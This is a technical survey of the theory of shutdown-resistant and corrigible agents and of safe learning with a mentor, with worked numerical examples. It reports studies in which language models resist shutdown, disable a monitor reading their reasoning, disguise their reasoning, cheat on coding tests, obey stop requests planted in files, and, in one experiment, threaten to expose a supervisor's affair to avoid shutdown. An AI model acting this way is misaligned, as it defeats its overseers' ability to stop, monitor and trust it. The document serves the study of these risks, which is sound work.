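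An optimal agent resists shutdown whenever continuing to run is worth more than 0, and it always chooses to replace its rewards. If a large enough reward lies beyond a catastrophic state, the agent goes through that state to reach it. These results depend heavily on the assumptions, especially the assumption that the agent scores higher by tampering with its rewards than by doing anything else. The shutdown result repeats the comparison of 95 points with 0, and making all rewards negative would only produce an agent that switches itself off.

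Nayebi proposes five objectives in its place, weighted so that a lower-priority objective cannot outweigh a higher-priority one. The game has one round, in which the agent can act without permission, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait. The table shows example weights that meet the theorem's conditions.

| Objective | Score in one round | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for proposing and waiting, −1 for acting or switching off | 8 |
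| Access to the off switch | 0 if the switch stays as likely to work, down to −1 otherwise | 5 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise | 4 |
| Low impact | 0 if other goals stay as achievable as before, −1 otherwise | 3 |
| The task | between −1 and 1 | 1 |

An agent that waits scores 16 points more on deference than one that acts. It can lose at most 8 points on truthfulness, 3 on impact and 2 on the task, a total of 13, so waiting scores at least 3 points more overall. By the same reasoning, telling the truth gains at least 3 points overall, and avoiding a high-impact message gains at least 1. The designer built these margins, called action gaps, into the reward.

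The bound on failure is once again a shortfall divided by a gap. If planning costs the agent at most $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ points and its learned objectives are off by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$, the chance that it acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has a high impact is at most

$$\Big(\tfrac13+\tfrac13+1\Big)\big(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}+4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}\big)$$

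With both errors at 0.01 points, that is about 8 percent.

The result for many rounds is far weaker. The proof must allow for the possibility that one round of good behavior lowers the score in every later round, so each margin must exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max}$ is the largest reward in a round. With these weights, $B_{\max}$ is 21, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ each margin would have to exceed 4,158 points, but the margins are only 1 and 3. Increasing the weights does not help, because it raises $B_{\max}$ as well as the margins.

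Nayebi states that weights alone cannot satisfy the condition once γ reaches one half, and proposes capping the rewards at longer horizons. But a cap that applies equally to every round also limits the margins. The ordering of the weights lowers the limit on γ further. The low-impact margin is at most the fourth weight, and $B_{\max}$ is more than four times that weight, so the condition requires γ below 1/9, an effective horizon of barely more than one step. The bound on failure also grows with each round, by a factor that approaches 1/γ.

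The five objectives still add up to a single number. The construction avoids the impossibility result because it rewards waiting directly and because the game has no action that overwrites the scores. Nayebi proves that if an outsider can rewrite the agent, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the modified agent will ever misbehave.

If an agent always waits for its overseer's decision, its safety depends on how well the overseer decides. In one of Nayebi's examples, every proposed action is worth −2 and stopping is worth −1, but the overseer approves everything. The agent does harm every time, even though it satisfies the one-round requirements.

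### Paying for the willingness to stop

Hudson starts with a simulated grid in which an agent heading for a target must cross a tile that may trigger a stop request. A button elsewhere on the grid disables these requests. By default, the agent crosses the tile and refuses to stop. If the designers forbid refusal, it makes a detour to press the button. If they reward stopping instead, it deliberately triggers requests.

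The corrigibility transformation changes the reward in two steps. The designers first let the agent refuse any request without losing reward, so it has no reason to give up reward for another way to block requests, even if it would score higher by continuing to run. Then, when the agent chooses an action, they give it an immediate reward equal to the value the action would have under the original goal if the agent refused all requests. If the agent agrees to accept requests, it gets the same reward plus a small bonus δ. The agent maximizes only this immediate reward.

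For the server agent, with a stop command certain to arrive and δ = 1, the values are as follows.

| Behavior | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Work and refuse to stop | 100 | 100 |
| Work and agree to stop | 0 | 101 |
| Disable the receiver, refuse to stop | 95 | 95 |
| Disable the receiver, agree to stop | 95 | 96 |

Refusing now has a gap of 1 point and disabling the receiver has a gap of at least 5. A theorem that limits expected regret to 0.02 points at that step would limit the chance of refusal to 2 percent. The designers can enlarge the gap by raising the bonus. A larger bonus gives the agent no reason to provoke a command, because an agent that is willing to stop gets the bonus whether or not a command comes.

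Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible and that, until the first request arrives, the agent performs as well as it would under the original goal. The theorem covers goals that assign no value to their own survival. The performance result also requires that an action have the same effects whatever goal the agent has.

The protection against blocking depends on how much score the agent loses by blocking. If the agent could disable the receiver without losing score, it would have no reason either to do so or to refrain, and Hudson advises making disruption reduce the agent's score at least slightly. In practice the agent also has to estimate the values in the table. If it can overrate one option and underrate another by 3 points each, a 5-point loss no longer protects the receiver. The transformation also does not prevent actions that block shutdown as a side effect.

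In the grid experiment, which had one authorized and one unauthorized source of stop requests, agents trained on the transformed reward usually disabled only the unauthorized source. The alternatives almost never did this. Hudson also described the transformed goal to three language models in a prompt, without training them on it. The models had to pass coding tests, which they could do only by cheating. The prompt warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found an intention to cheat. Models that knew how to disable the monitor did so in 73 percent of runs without the transformed goal and 1 percent with it. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17 percent to 0.1 percent. The models cheated in about 90 percent of runs either way, so willingness to stop did not reduce specification gaming.

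### No preference between long and short lives

Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out a theorem, proved by Thornley in 2024, about an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, press it, or try to prevent anyone from pressing it. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen when the button is unpressed to what it expects when it is pressed, it will reliably prevent the pressing, and if it has the opposite preference, it will press the button itself. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive, that it plans ahead by predicting its own later choices, and that it does not care in itself whether it has manipulated the button. Thorstad suggests denying this last assumption, since an agent might prefer on the whole to continue and still prefer to stop when asked.

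Thornley's own solution is to remove the preference. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that have preferences between two courses of events of the same length but none between a shorter and a longer one. Suppose the server agent earns 10 points in a short life and 100 in a long one. Blocking the stop command lowers either score by 5 points but raises the chance of a long life from 10 to 90 percent. An agent that maximizes its expected total blocks the command, since that raises the total from 19 to 86 points. An agent that compares only lives of equal length doesn't block it, because blocking would earn it 5 points instead of 10 in a short life and 95 instead of 100 in a long one.

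Such an agent does not rank all its policies by a single total score, so ordinary regret does not apply to it. A performance theorem would have to bound its regret separately for each length of life. Hudson argues that the proposal can reduce performance and does not fully secure corrigibility, because the agent treats surviving a shutdown command as certain even when the chance is tiny. A plan that earns score only after that unlikely survival can then count for as much as one that earns score in the ordinary case.

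### How often models refuse to stop

None of these constructions comes with a proof about commercial language models, so the evidence about those models is experimental. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a list of math problems. Partway through, a message warned each model that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 2 percent of runs when told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

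Thorstad doubts that this result supports fears of catastrophe, because nothing harmful was at stake, the study used a single task, and the resistance that remained after clearer instructions came mostly from one model. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind attribute the original result to conflicting instructions, a simpler explanation. When they explicitly told three models to comply by continuing to request problems, the resistance disappeared, though they caution that it might return in a modified setting. Both explanations are consistent with the calculation of the gap, because the models had one stated goal and stopping meant giving it up.

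*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserts a stop request into a recording of an agent at work and asks a model to continue from there. It tests seven models on 50 programming tasks each from SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, which are standard benchmarks, and SWE-chat, which contains sessions with real developers. Each model receives six wordings of the request at ten points in each recording, which makes 63,000 tests in total. The model can check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. A response counts as non-compliant if the model refuses or postpones the stop, or simply keeps working.

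| Model | SWE-bench (%) | Terminal-Bench (%) | SWE-chat (%) | Terminal-Bench, no signature check (%) | Stops on planted requests (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 47.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 6.7 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 29.1 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 4.0 | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 7.3 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 3.7 | 12 |
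| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0 | 23.0 | 1 |

The last column shows how often a model stopped because of a fake request hidden in a file or query result. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always complied with genuine requests but obeyed most of the fake ones too. Fable 5 ignored almost all the fake requests, but without the signature check it also disregarded 23 percent of genuine requests on Terminal-Bench. Some apparent resistance is therefore doubt about who sent the request.

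Doubt about the request explains only some of the resistance. On SWE-chat, 61 percent of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed the signature. Models often responded that the task came first or that they were nearly finished. If resistance came mainly from a drive to finish, it should increase near the end of a task, when the reward for finishing is close. On SWE-bench the rate rises from 0.3 percent in the earliest tenth of the recording to 1.2 percent in the last. On Terminal-Bench it peaks near the middle and then falls, largely because Qwen becomes less suspicious of the request.

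Biyani and colleagues test only what a model does after a request arrives. A model that persuaded its operators never to send one would get a perfect score. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested for something closer to this, in an experiment Thorstad also describes. Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. It threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor canceled the shutdown.

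## Irreversible mistakes and guarantees that rely on a mentor

Operators can restart an agent they shut down by mistake, but nobody can restore a database once its only backup is gone. The server agent is then in a trap, a state from which it can never approach the best achievable score. Small enough regret would mean that the agent rarely enters a trap, but such regret is hard to prove when the agent may have to enter a trap to discover that it is one.

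### One untested action

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a pair of environments in which no learner can do well in both. In one, the agent earns 1 point at every step as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it moves to another state and earns 0 forever, whatever it does. In the other environment, a and b are swapped. On the company's servers, a and b could be two undocumented commands, one that deletes temporary files and one that wipes the database along with its backup.

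Before its first action, the agent has the same information in both environments, so it takes action a with the same probability x in both. It therefore wipes the database with probability 1−x in one environment and x in the other. An agent that runs the wrong command loses all T points of a T-step run, so expected regret is at least (1−x)T in one environment and xT in the other. These bounds add up to T, so for any algorithm, expected regret is at least T/2 in at least one of the environments and grows in proportion to time.

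The argument resembles the one about corrupt rewards, where two worlds also looked the same to the agent. Here the reward signal is accurate but arrives too late. A slot-machine player who tries the worse machine loses 0.1 points on average and learns something useful for the next round. The server agent also learns which command was safe after one wrong command, but it can no longer use that knowledge.

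Kosoy concludes that the agent needs prior knowledge. People already have this knowledge for any task they can do, but much of it is intuitive and hard to specify formally. That makes it attractive to let the agent learn from a person while it acts.

### Two ways to assume the problem away

Most regret theorems instead rely on assumptions that exclude irreversible mistakes. Some theorists assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so an agent that makes a mistake loses at most the points it misses on the way back. Even a very small bound of this kind may place no limit on deleting a backup, because the theorem does not cover environments in which deletion is permanent.

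Other theorists divide time into episodes. Resetting the environment after each one is possible in a simulator but not on live servers. Theorists can instead leave the environment as it is and measure each episode's regret against the best policy starting from whatever state the agent has reached. Suppose each episode lasts 100 steps and the agent wipes the database in the third episode. From the fourth episode onward, even the best policy earns nothing, so the agent's regret stops growing. After 10,000 episodes, the agent has lost nearly a million points, but its regret by this measure is at most 300.

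Kosoy points out that such algorithms, when designed for broad classes of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter because they keep exploring. An agent that picks one of ten commands at random in 1 percent of steps will run the fatal one about once in 1,000 steps. The chance that it avoids that command for 5,000 steps is less than 1 percent.

### Agents that have to try everything

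*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines a very lenient performance standard called strong asymptotic optimality. An agent meets it if, in every environment that a computer program could simulate, the agent's expected future score approaches the best score achievable from its current position. An agent in a trap meets this standard easily, since no agent could do better from there.

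Even so, they prove that every such agent, with probability 1, makes every conceivable event either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, after some point, there is no recurring, recognizable situation in which a plan of fixed length would cause it with at least some fixed probability. The agent therefore either gets destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. A real-world agent that loses that ability usually loses many others too, so they call it incapacitated.

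The theorem assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action brings the agent's value arbitrarily close to the maximum in the long run. Perfect rewards can still occur occasionally. The proof is by contradiction. If an agent ran a certain command only nine times in its life, despite endless opportunities to run it again, a program could simulate a world that matches the real one until the tenth run and gives perfect rewards forever after it. The agent would observe the same things in that world, so it would also stop at nine and pass up a perfect score at every later opportunity. The gap between its score and a perfect one would never shrink to zero, which contradicts asymptotic optimality.

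The same reasoning works for any number of runs, so the agent must keep repeating the command forever. If each run has at least a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 runs is at most 0.7 percent, and that chance approaches zero as the number of runs grows.

The servers' owners can bring about the harmless outcome for the only backup by taking away the agent's permission to delete it. They would have to do the same for every other irreversible act, including those they have not thought of. The theorem does not give a date for any of these events, and it applies only to agents that must eventually do well in every computable world. An agent with a narrower guarantee can rule out some possibilities in advance.

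An agent that maximizes its average score over a prior can also decide that exploring is no longer worthwhile. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives either 0 forever, or 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a 50 percent belief that the reward is 0 forever. With γ = 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start raises the expected score from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and still gets 0, that belief rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent chooses the certain 0.5. This seems sensible, but in some worlds the agent misses a better reward for the rest of its life, so it is not asymptotically optimal.

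### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues propose a different standard and an agent, Mentee, that meets it. Mentee leaves all exploration to a mentor, as the agent in the sealed room does, and otherwise maximizes expected reward under its current beliefs. Unlike that agent, it plans beyond a single episode. They again prove that the agent needs the mentor less and less often and eventually does at least as well as the mentor.

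They tested a simplified version of Mentee in a 10-by-10 grid where each cell had a 20 percent chance of containing a trap that gave −30 points a step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It also scored higher than its mentor and asked for help in only about 7 percent of steps.

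The theorem does not guarantee that Mentee is safe. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee could generalize badly and enter a trap while exploiting its beliefs. The theorem also compares performance starting from the agent's current situation, so a Mentee that is already in a trap can satisfy it.

Cohen had earlier doubted that much more was possible. In *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, a post about what to aim for after the proof for the sealed-room agent, Cohen imagines an agent that correctly learns what people want from evidence. Some sequence of observations would convince this agent that everyone is better off dead. Cosmic rays could produce that sequence by flipping bits in its memory, so its lifetime risk is above zero. Cohen was willing to accept this particular risk, but wanted to know whether theorists could aim for anything stronger than safety in the limit.

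Kosoy replied that delegative reinforcement learning already offers something stronger. Its regret bound applies at each sufficiently long finite horizon, so a reader can calculate the remaining risk. Another commenter suggested guaranteeing that the agent is nearly optimal with high probability by a given time. The two positions are compatible. Cosmic rays rule out a lifetime risk of exactly zero, but a regret bound doesn't guarantee zero risk. An owner who can tolerate a risk of 0.01 percent needs a finite bound, and a guarantee that holds only in the limit would not help.

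### How delegative reinforcement learning works

In Kosoy's scheme, the agent can act directly or delegate the step to the mentor. When it delegates, it sees what the mentor does and what happens next. The mentor must satisfy two conditions in every state:

- The mentor never takes an action that destroys long-run value.
- With a probability of more than ε, the mentor takes an action that is optimal for a sufficiently long horizon.

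Kosoy calls such a mentor "sane". The mentor can waste most of its time on harmless but useless actions, as long as it sometimes takes the best action.

The agent begins with N equally likely hypotheses. Each describes how the environment responds to actions and how the mentor behaves. At regular intervals, the agent picks one hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and plans as if it were true. Before each action, the agent checks whether every hypothesis it has not discarded gives the mentor some chance of taking that action in the current state. If so, the agent takes the action; otherwise, it delegates to the mentor.

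This solves the problem of the two commands, purge and sweep. Under one hypothesis, purge is safe and the mentor runs it in 10 percent of steps. Under the other, the same is true of sweep. In the remaining steps the mentor waits, which is harmless but earns less. The agent picks the first hypothesis and would run purge, but a mentor who fits the second hypothesis would never do so, so the agent delegates. If the mentor waits, the agent learns nothing. Once the mentor runs purge, the second hypothesis is ruled out and the agent can run purge on its own. This takes ten delegations on average, and nobody has to wipe a database to identify the dangerous command. From then on the agent outperforms the mentor, because it runs the useful command at every step.

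After each observation, the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. Without this rule, a one-in-a-million hypothesis that some routine command is fatal would make the agent delegate every time it wanted to use the command, until it saw the mentor do so. Discarding such hypotheses means taking a calculated risk. If the agent discards the true hypothesis, the safety check no longer protects it. (If the agent discards the hypothesis it is currently following, it takes any action that still passes the check until the next interval, and delegates if there is none.)

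Cohen and colleagues describe this agent as taking an action only if it has already seen the mentor take it in the same state. Kosoy had rejected that reading in the earlier exchange. The agent needs only enough confidence that the mentor could take the action, and it can get that confidence from what the mentor did in other states, if the hypotheses link those states to the current one. The regret bound therefore depends on the number of hypotheses rather than the number of states.

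### What a smaller risk costs

For any of the N hypotheses that turns out to be true, Kosoy proves that normalized regret is at most

$$C\,\Big(N^6\ln N\,\big(\tfrac1\epsilon+|A|\big)(\bar t+1)\Big)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$$

where |A| is the number of actions, $\bar t$ is roughly the number of points that a recoverable mistake can cost, and C is an unspecified constant. The number of delegations grows as $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on regret falls to a tenth and the number of delegations rises tenfold, so the agent delegates a thousandth as large a share of its steps.

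The constants are large even for a small problem. Suppose there are ten hypotheses and five actions, the mentor has ε = 0.1, and a recoverable mistake loses up to 9 points. If C is 1, the theorem excludes nothing until the horizon exceeds about 350 million steps. To guarantee a regret of 0.02, the horizon must be about 2 × 10¹⁵ steps, or 68 million years at one step per second.

Lowering the risk further requires a far longer horizon. If falling into a trap has a normalized gap of 0.5, a regret of 0.02 limits the chance of an early fall to 4 percent. Lowering that limit to 0.01 percent requires regret 400 times smaller. Because regret shrinks only as the fourth root of 1−γ, the horizon must be 400⁴, or about 2.6 × 10¹⁰, times longer, and the permitted number of delegations is 400 times larger. The owner usually cannot choose such a horizon because the length of the task is fixed.

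Much of this cost comes from asking for a nearly optimal score as well as safety. An earlier version of the proof allows a more direct calculation. Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, shows that the agent's behavior differs from that of an idealized agent, which never takes a value-destroying action, with a probability of at most 2(N−1)η, averaged over the hypotheses. The idealized agent delegates at most

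$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta\,\ln\!\big(1+\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{(1-\epsilon)/\epsilon}\big)}$$

times on average. Neither figure depends on the horizon. With ten hypotheses and ε = 0.1, an average trap risk of 4 percent allows η = 0.0022 and about 27,000 delegations. A risk of 0.01 percent requires η = 0.0000056 and allows about 11 million delegations. The owners can therefore buy safety with the mentor's time instead of a longer horizon, but the agent may then earn much less than the best policy, because it leaves so many steps to a mentor who is often idle.

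These are upper limits, and an agent may need far less help. For the two commands, with η = 0.01, the formula gives a limit of about 1,800 delegations, while the agent needs ten on average.

Kosoy's earlier version also covers "corrupt" states, in which neither the reward nor the mentor's advice is still reliable. If the mentor never enters such a state, the same check keeps the agent out of it. A server agent that has only seen operators leave the log alone would delegate rather than edit the log if at least one of its remaining hypotheses rules out an operator making that edit.

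### Multiplying the chances of survival

Regret in points is an indirect way to measure the risk of a single disaster. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, let the payoff $\mu_t$ at each step be the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. The probability of getting through the whole run is then the product of the payoffs. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's:

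$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(s_t,\pi^m(s_t))-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(s_t,a_t)$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. Both products use the states that the agent encounters.

Sublinear regret is far too weak for ruling out catastrophe. Suppose the risk of catastrophe at each step of a T-step run is 1/√T, which is 0.1 percent when T is a million. The average risk goes to zero as runs get longer, so the agent is learning by the usual standard. But its chance of surviving all million steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is less than 10⁻⁴³⁴. The total risk over the run has to go to zero, not only the average risk per step.

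Although risk accumulates over any single run, the total can be smaller for a run planned to be longer, because an agent set up for ten million steps uses a stricter standard of caution from its first step than one set up for a million.

The agent cannot learn from its payoffs, because nobody observes the probability of a catastrophe that did not happen. It learns only by asking the mentor, and Plaut and colleagues want the share of steps in which it asks to go to zero as well. They prove that this is impossible in general. If an algorithm's share of such steps goes to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

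To see why, suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and divide this range into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe. The other carries a small risk, which rises from zero at the section's edges to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. Which action is safe varies from section to section with no pattern. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of them. It therefore takes the risky action in about 450,000 steps, with an average risk of 1 in 40,000 per step. The agent has roughly a 1 in 77,000 chance of surviving, while the mentor always survives.

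### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

To obtain a positive result, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough for an ordinary learning algorithm to learn when mistakes are harmless. This excludes the patternless mentor. They also need knowledge to transfer between similar situations. For any two states s and s′,

$$\big|\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s'))\big|\le L\,\|s-s'\|$$

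If an operator restarts a machine when its disk is 70 percent full, doing the same at 71 percent should add little risk. This assumption can fail when a small measured difference matters a lot. In a medical example from their later work, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry similar risks. But if the risk jumps at 3 mm, the distance measure has to treat the two spots as very different.

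Their algorithm combines an ordinary learner with a test for unfamiliar situations. The learner predicts what the mentor would do, which limits how many mistakes the agent makes. The agent then finds the nearest earlier situation in which it asked the mentor and was given that same action. If that situation is close enough to the current one, the agent acts, and otherwise it asks the mentor. This test limits how dangerous any one mistake can be. The agent also asks at random from time to time to keep the learner accurate.

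*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward, using three reductions, each turning a guarantee for one problem into a guarantee for a harder one.

The construction turns a learner that sees the correct answer after every prediction into one that learns only from occasional questions. Adding the distance test produces an agent that avoids catastrophe almost as well as the mentor. Any agent with this guarantee also provably earns nearly as much reward as the mentor in an environment with traps and no resets. Since the agent never sees payoffs, its guarantee must hold for every admissible definition of catastrophe at once, including those that count entering a given set of states as catastrophe. The agent therefore reaches much the same states and earns much the same rewards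 as the mentor. If the total expected irreversible damage is at most r, regret over T steps is at most (T+1)r.

Suppose one number describes each situation, L is 1, and we ignore logarithms and other constants. In a million steps the agent asks about 32,000 questions and makes about 32 mistakes, each with a risk of at most 0.1 percent. The total risk beyond the mentor's own is about 3.2 percent, and the agent earns at most about 32,000 points less than the mentor.

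With n numbers per situation, both the total added risk and the share of steps with a question shrink as

$$T^{-1/(2n+2)}$$

For n = 1, this is the same fourth root as in delegative reinforcement learning. For n = 10, the formula gives 53 percent after a million steps, so the agent may ask the mentor at roughly every other step. Reaching 1 percent takes 10⁴⁴ steps. A realistic description of a server has far more than ten dimensions. Plaut and colleagues call the bound "only barely sublinear" and suggest starting the agent with a set of recorded decisions, so that it doesn't have to ask live questions in every region. They also acknowledge that the algorithm needs an exact measure of distance, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and that nobody has one.

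Because the agent ignores observed reward, the result applies to any reward function, including the intended one. An edited log cannot mislead this agent about its goal, so it does not need the cross-checks that other agents use against corrupt rewards. However, the theorem compares the agent with the mentor rather than with the best policy. In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent observes its reward and can approach the best possible score even if the mentor performs poorly.

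### Doing nothing instead of asking

A mentor may be unavailable or too expensive. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) replaces the mentor with an option to abstain. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a ready-made policy. Committing earns at most 1 point but can lose any amount. The policy earns a positive reward in a fully familiar situation, and its reward changes by at most L points per unit of distance from that situation.

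Two worlds again show the limits of what the agent can do. Suppose every situation lies at distance T from the familiar one, and committing always earns 1 point in one world but loses LT−1 points in the other. An agent that never commits forgoes T points in the good world, and one that commits even once can lose about LT points in the bad world, so the agent has linear regret in one of them. Liaw and Plaut also show that if very unfamiliar situations are common enough to make the average distance infinite, an agent that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret.

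Their algorithm abstains whenever the distance is greater than about ln T, which is 14 units in a run of a million rounds. It divides the region inside that limit into small cells and commits in each cell until the results show that committing there is harmful. The regret bound is of order

$$(L+\sigma^2)\,T^{(n+1)/(n+2)}(\ln T)^{n+1}+T\,\bar\nu(\ln T)$$

where σ measures the noise in the rewards and $\bar\nu(\ln T)$ is the share of situations that lie beyond the limit. An agent that always abstains loses at most 1 point a round. With one dimension, L+σ² = 1 and no constants, the first term alone does not fall below that level until about 25 million rounds.

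Inside the trusted region, the agent commits unless it has evidence of harm, and with L = 1 it can lose about 14 points from a single mistake there. This is acceptable if losses grow gradually with distance, but deleting the only backup can be a familiar operation that causes unlimited loss. The smoothness assumption excludes such a case. Liaw and Plaut point out that no error in their model is permanent in an absolute sense, since any finite loss becomes negligible in a long enough run. They suggest traps for future work.

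Abstaining must also be safe. A server agent that does nothing while a disk fills up may cause the failure that abstaining was meant to prevent, and a self-driving car cannot safely stop making decisions on a motorway.

### What each proof takes from its mentor

The proofs differ in how much they demand of the mentor and in what the agent achieves in return.

| Agent | What the proof needs | What the agent achieves |
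|---|---|---|
| Mentee | A mentor whose policy is among the agent's hypotheses, with no requirement that it be safe | Eventually at least the mentor's value from the agent's current position |
| Delegative reinforcement learning | A mentor who never destroys long-run value and sometimes acts optimally | A nearly optimal score for a long horizon |
| Asking when unfamiliar | A mentor with a fixed, learnable policy that transfers to similar states | Nearly the mentor's score and safety |
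| Abstaining | No mentor, but a safe way to do nothing and a familiar situation where acting helps | Nearly the score of the best choice between acting and abstaining |

An agent that is only as safe as its mentor needs an extremely safe mentor. If the mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe at each step, the chance of getting through a million steps is 37 percent, and an agent with zero regret does no better. To have a 99 percent chance of surviving those steps, the mentor's risk per step must be about one in 100 million. Plaut and colleagues suggest that people should perhaps avoid high-stakes applications where no mentor is almost always safe.

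Delegative reinforcement learning is even less tolerant of mentor error, because its safety check only tests whether the mentor has some chance of taking an action. Suppose the mentor is an operator who mistakenly deletes the last backup once in 10,000 steps. If all the agent's hypotheses allow for that error, deletion passes the check, and the agent may delete the backup deliberately when it follows a hypothesis that wrongly rates deletion as best. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the mentor never takes such an action.

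Kosoy called the requirement unrealistic for humans. It also rules out one of the main reasons to want a powerful agent, since a mentor who avoids every catastrophe does not need an agent to prevent one. In the exchange with Cohen, Kosoy mentioned a later version that allows the mentor a small chance of losing long-run value. Kosoy also proposed keeping the agent's behavior statistically close to the mentor's, as the χ² penalty does for agents with an imperfect reward. If the mentor loses long-run value only slowly, so does any policy that stays close enough to the mentor's.

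The mentor's knowledge matters as much as its care. An operator who does not know that a backup is the last one may delete it, so asking that operator for help may not save it. Kosoy suggests judging the mentor's sanity by the mentor's own beliefs instead of by the facts. The theorem would then guarantee a nearly optimal result according to those beliefs, so building the agent would be the mentor's best available strategy. An agent with that guarantee could still delete the last backup if its mentor believed there was another.

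## Whether the proof covers the machine that was built

Delegative reinforcement learning keeps the server agent out of traps only if one of the agent's hypotheses is true. The proof for the agent in the sealed room relies on the same assumption, called realizability. Mathematics alone cannot establish realizability, because it is a claim about the servers, the customers and everything else the agent will deal with. The proofs also assume that the machine carries out the algorithm in the theorem and affects the world only through the actions the theorem covers.

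### A world larger than the agent

Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that realizability is often unrealistic for agents in the physical world. An exact description of the world would have an astronomical number of states, and the agent could not compute predictions from it. The server agent's world also includes the computer that runs the agent, so an exact hypothesis would have to contain a copy of the agent and all its hypotheses.

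Even in small worlds, a proof's assumptions can fail when there are other learners. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players of a known game, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may fall outside it. If Bob's does, Alice's assumption about him is false. Theorists call this the grain-of-truth problem. One partial solution gives both players a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that predicts programs that can themselves consult it. But there are many possible oracles, and Kosoy notes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that all the agents must use the same one, as if someone had coordinated their designs.

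A Bayesian learner can become confident and wrong when all its hypotheses are false. Suppose the server agent considers two equally likely hypotheses about a disk, that it fails in 1 percent of steps or in 50 percent. In fact the disk works for 1,000 steps and then fails at every step. The good steps multiply the odds in favor of the 1 percent hypothesis by (0.99/0.5)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10²⁹⁷. Each failure then divides those odds by 50, so it takes 175 failures in a row before the agent finds the 50 percent hypothesis more likely. A regret bound that covers only these two hypotheses does not apply, because both are false.

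Some theorists add a term to the regret bound that grows with the distance between the true environment and the nearest hypothesis. If the mismatch adds 0.01 points of loss per step, the bound allows 10,000 points of loss over a million steps on top of the ordinary regret, and further learning does not reduce this extra loss. Appel and Kosoy object that such bounds typically need an approximation that is good in every state, whereas realistic approximations are often good only in particular regions.

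### Hypotheses that leave some facts open

Kosoy and Appel's alternative, infra-Bayesianism, lets a hypothesis predict some things and not others. Each hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, which means the set also contains every mixture of its members. For example, a household robot could have fixed probabilities for the movements of its own arm but only a range of possibilities for what people will do. The true environment then only has to stay within the limits of at least one hypothesis.

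Kosoy and Pathak study the simplest version, which they call a robust bandit. An adversary picks a true hypothesis h* at the start and does not reveal it. In each round the learner chooses an action x, the adversary chooses any distribution P from the set h*(x), and the learner sees an outcome y drawn from P. The learner's regret over T rounds is

$$R_T=T\,V^*-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(x_t,y_t)\Big],\qquad V^*=\max_x\min_{P\in h^*(x)}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}[r(x,y)]$$

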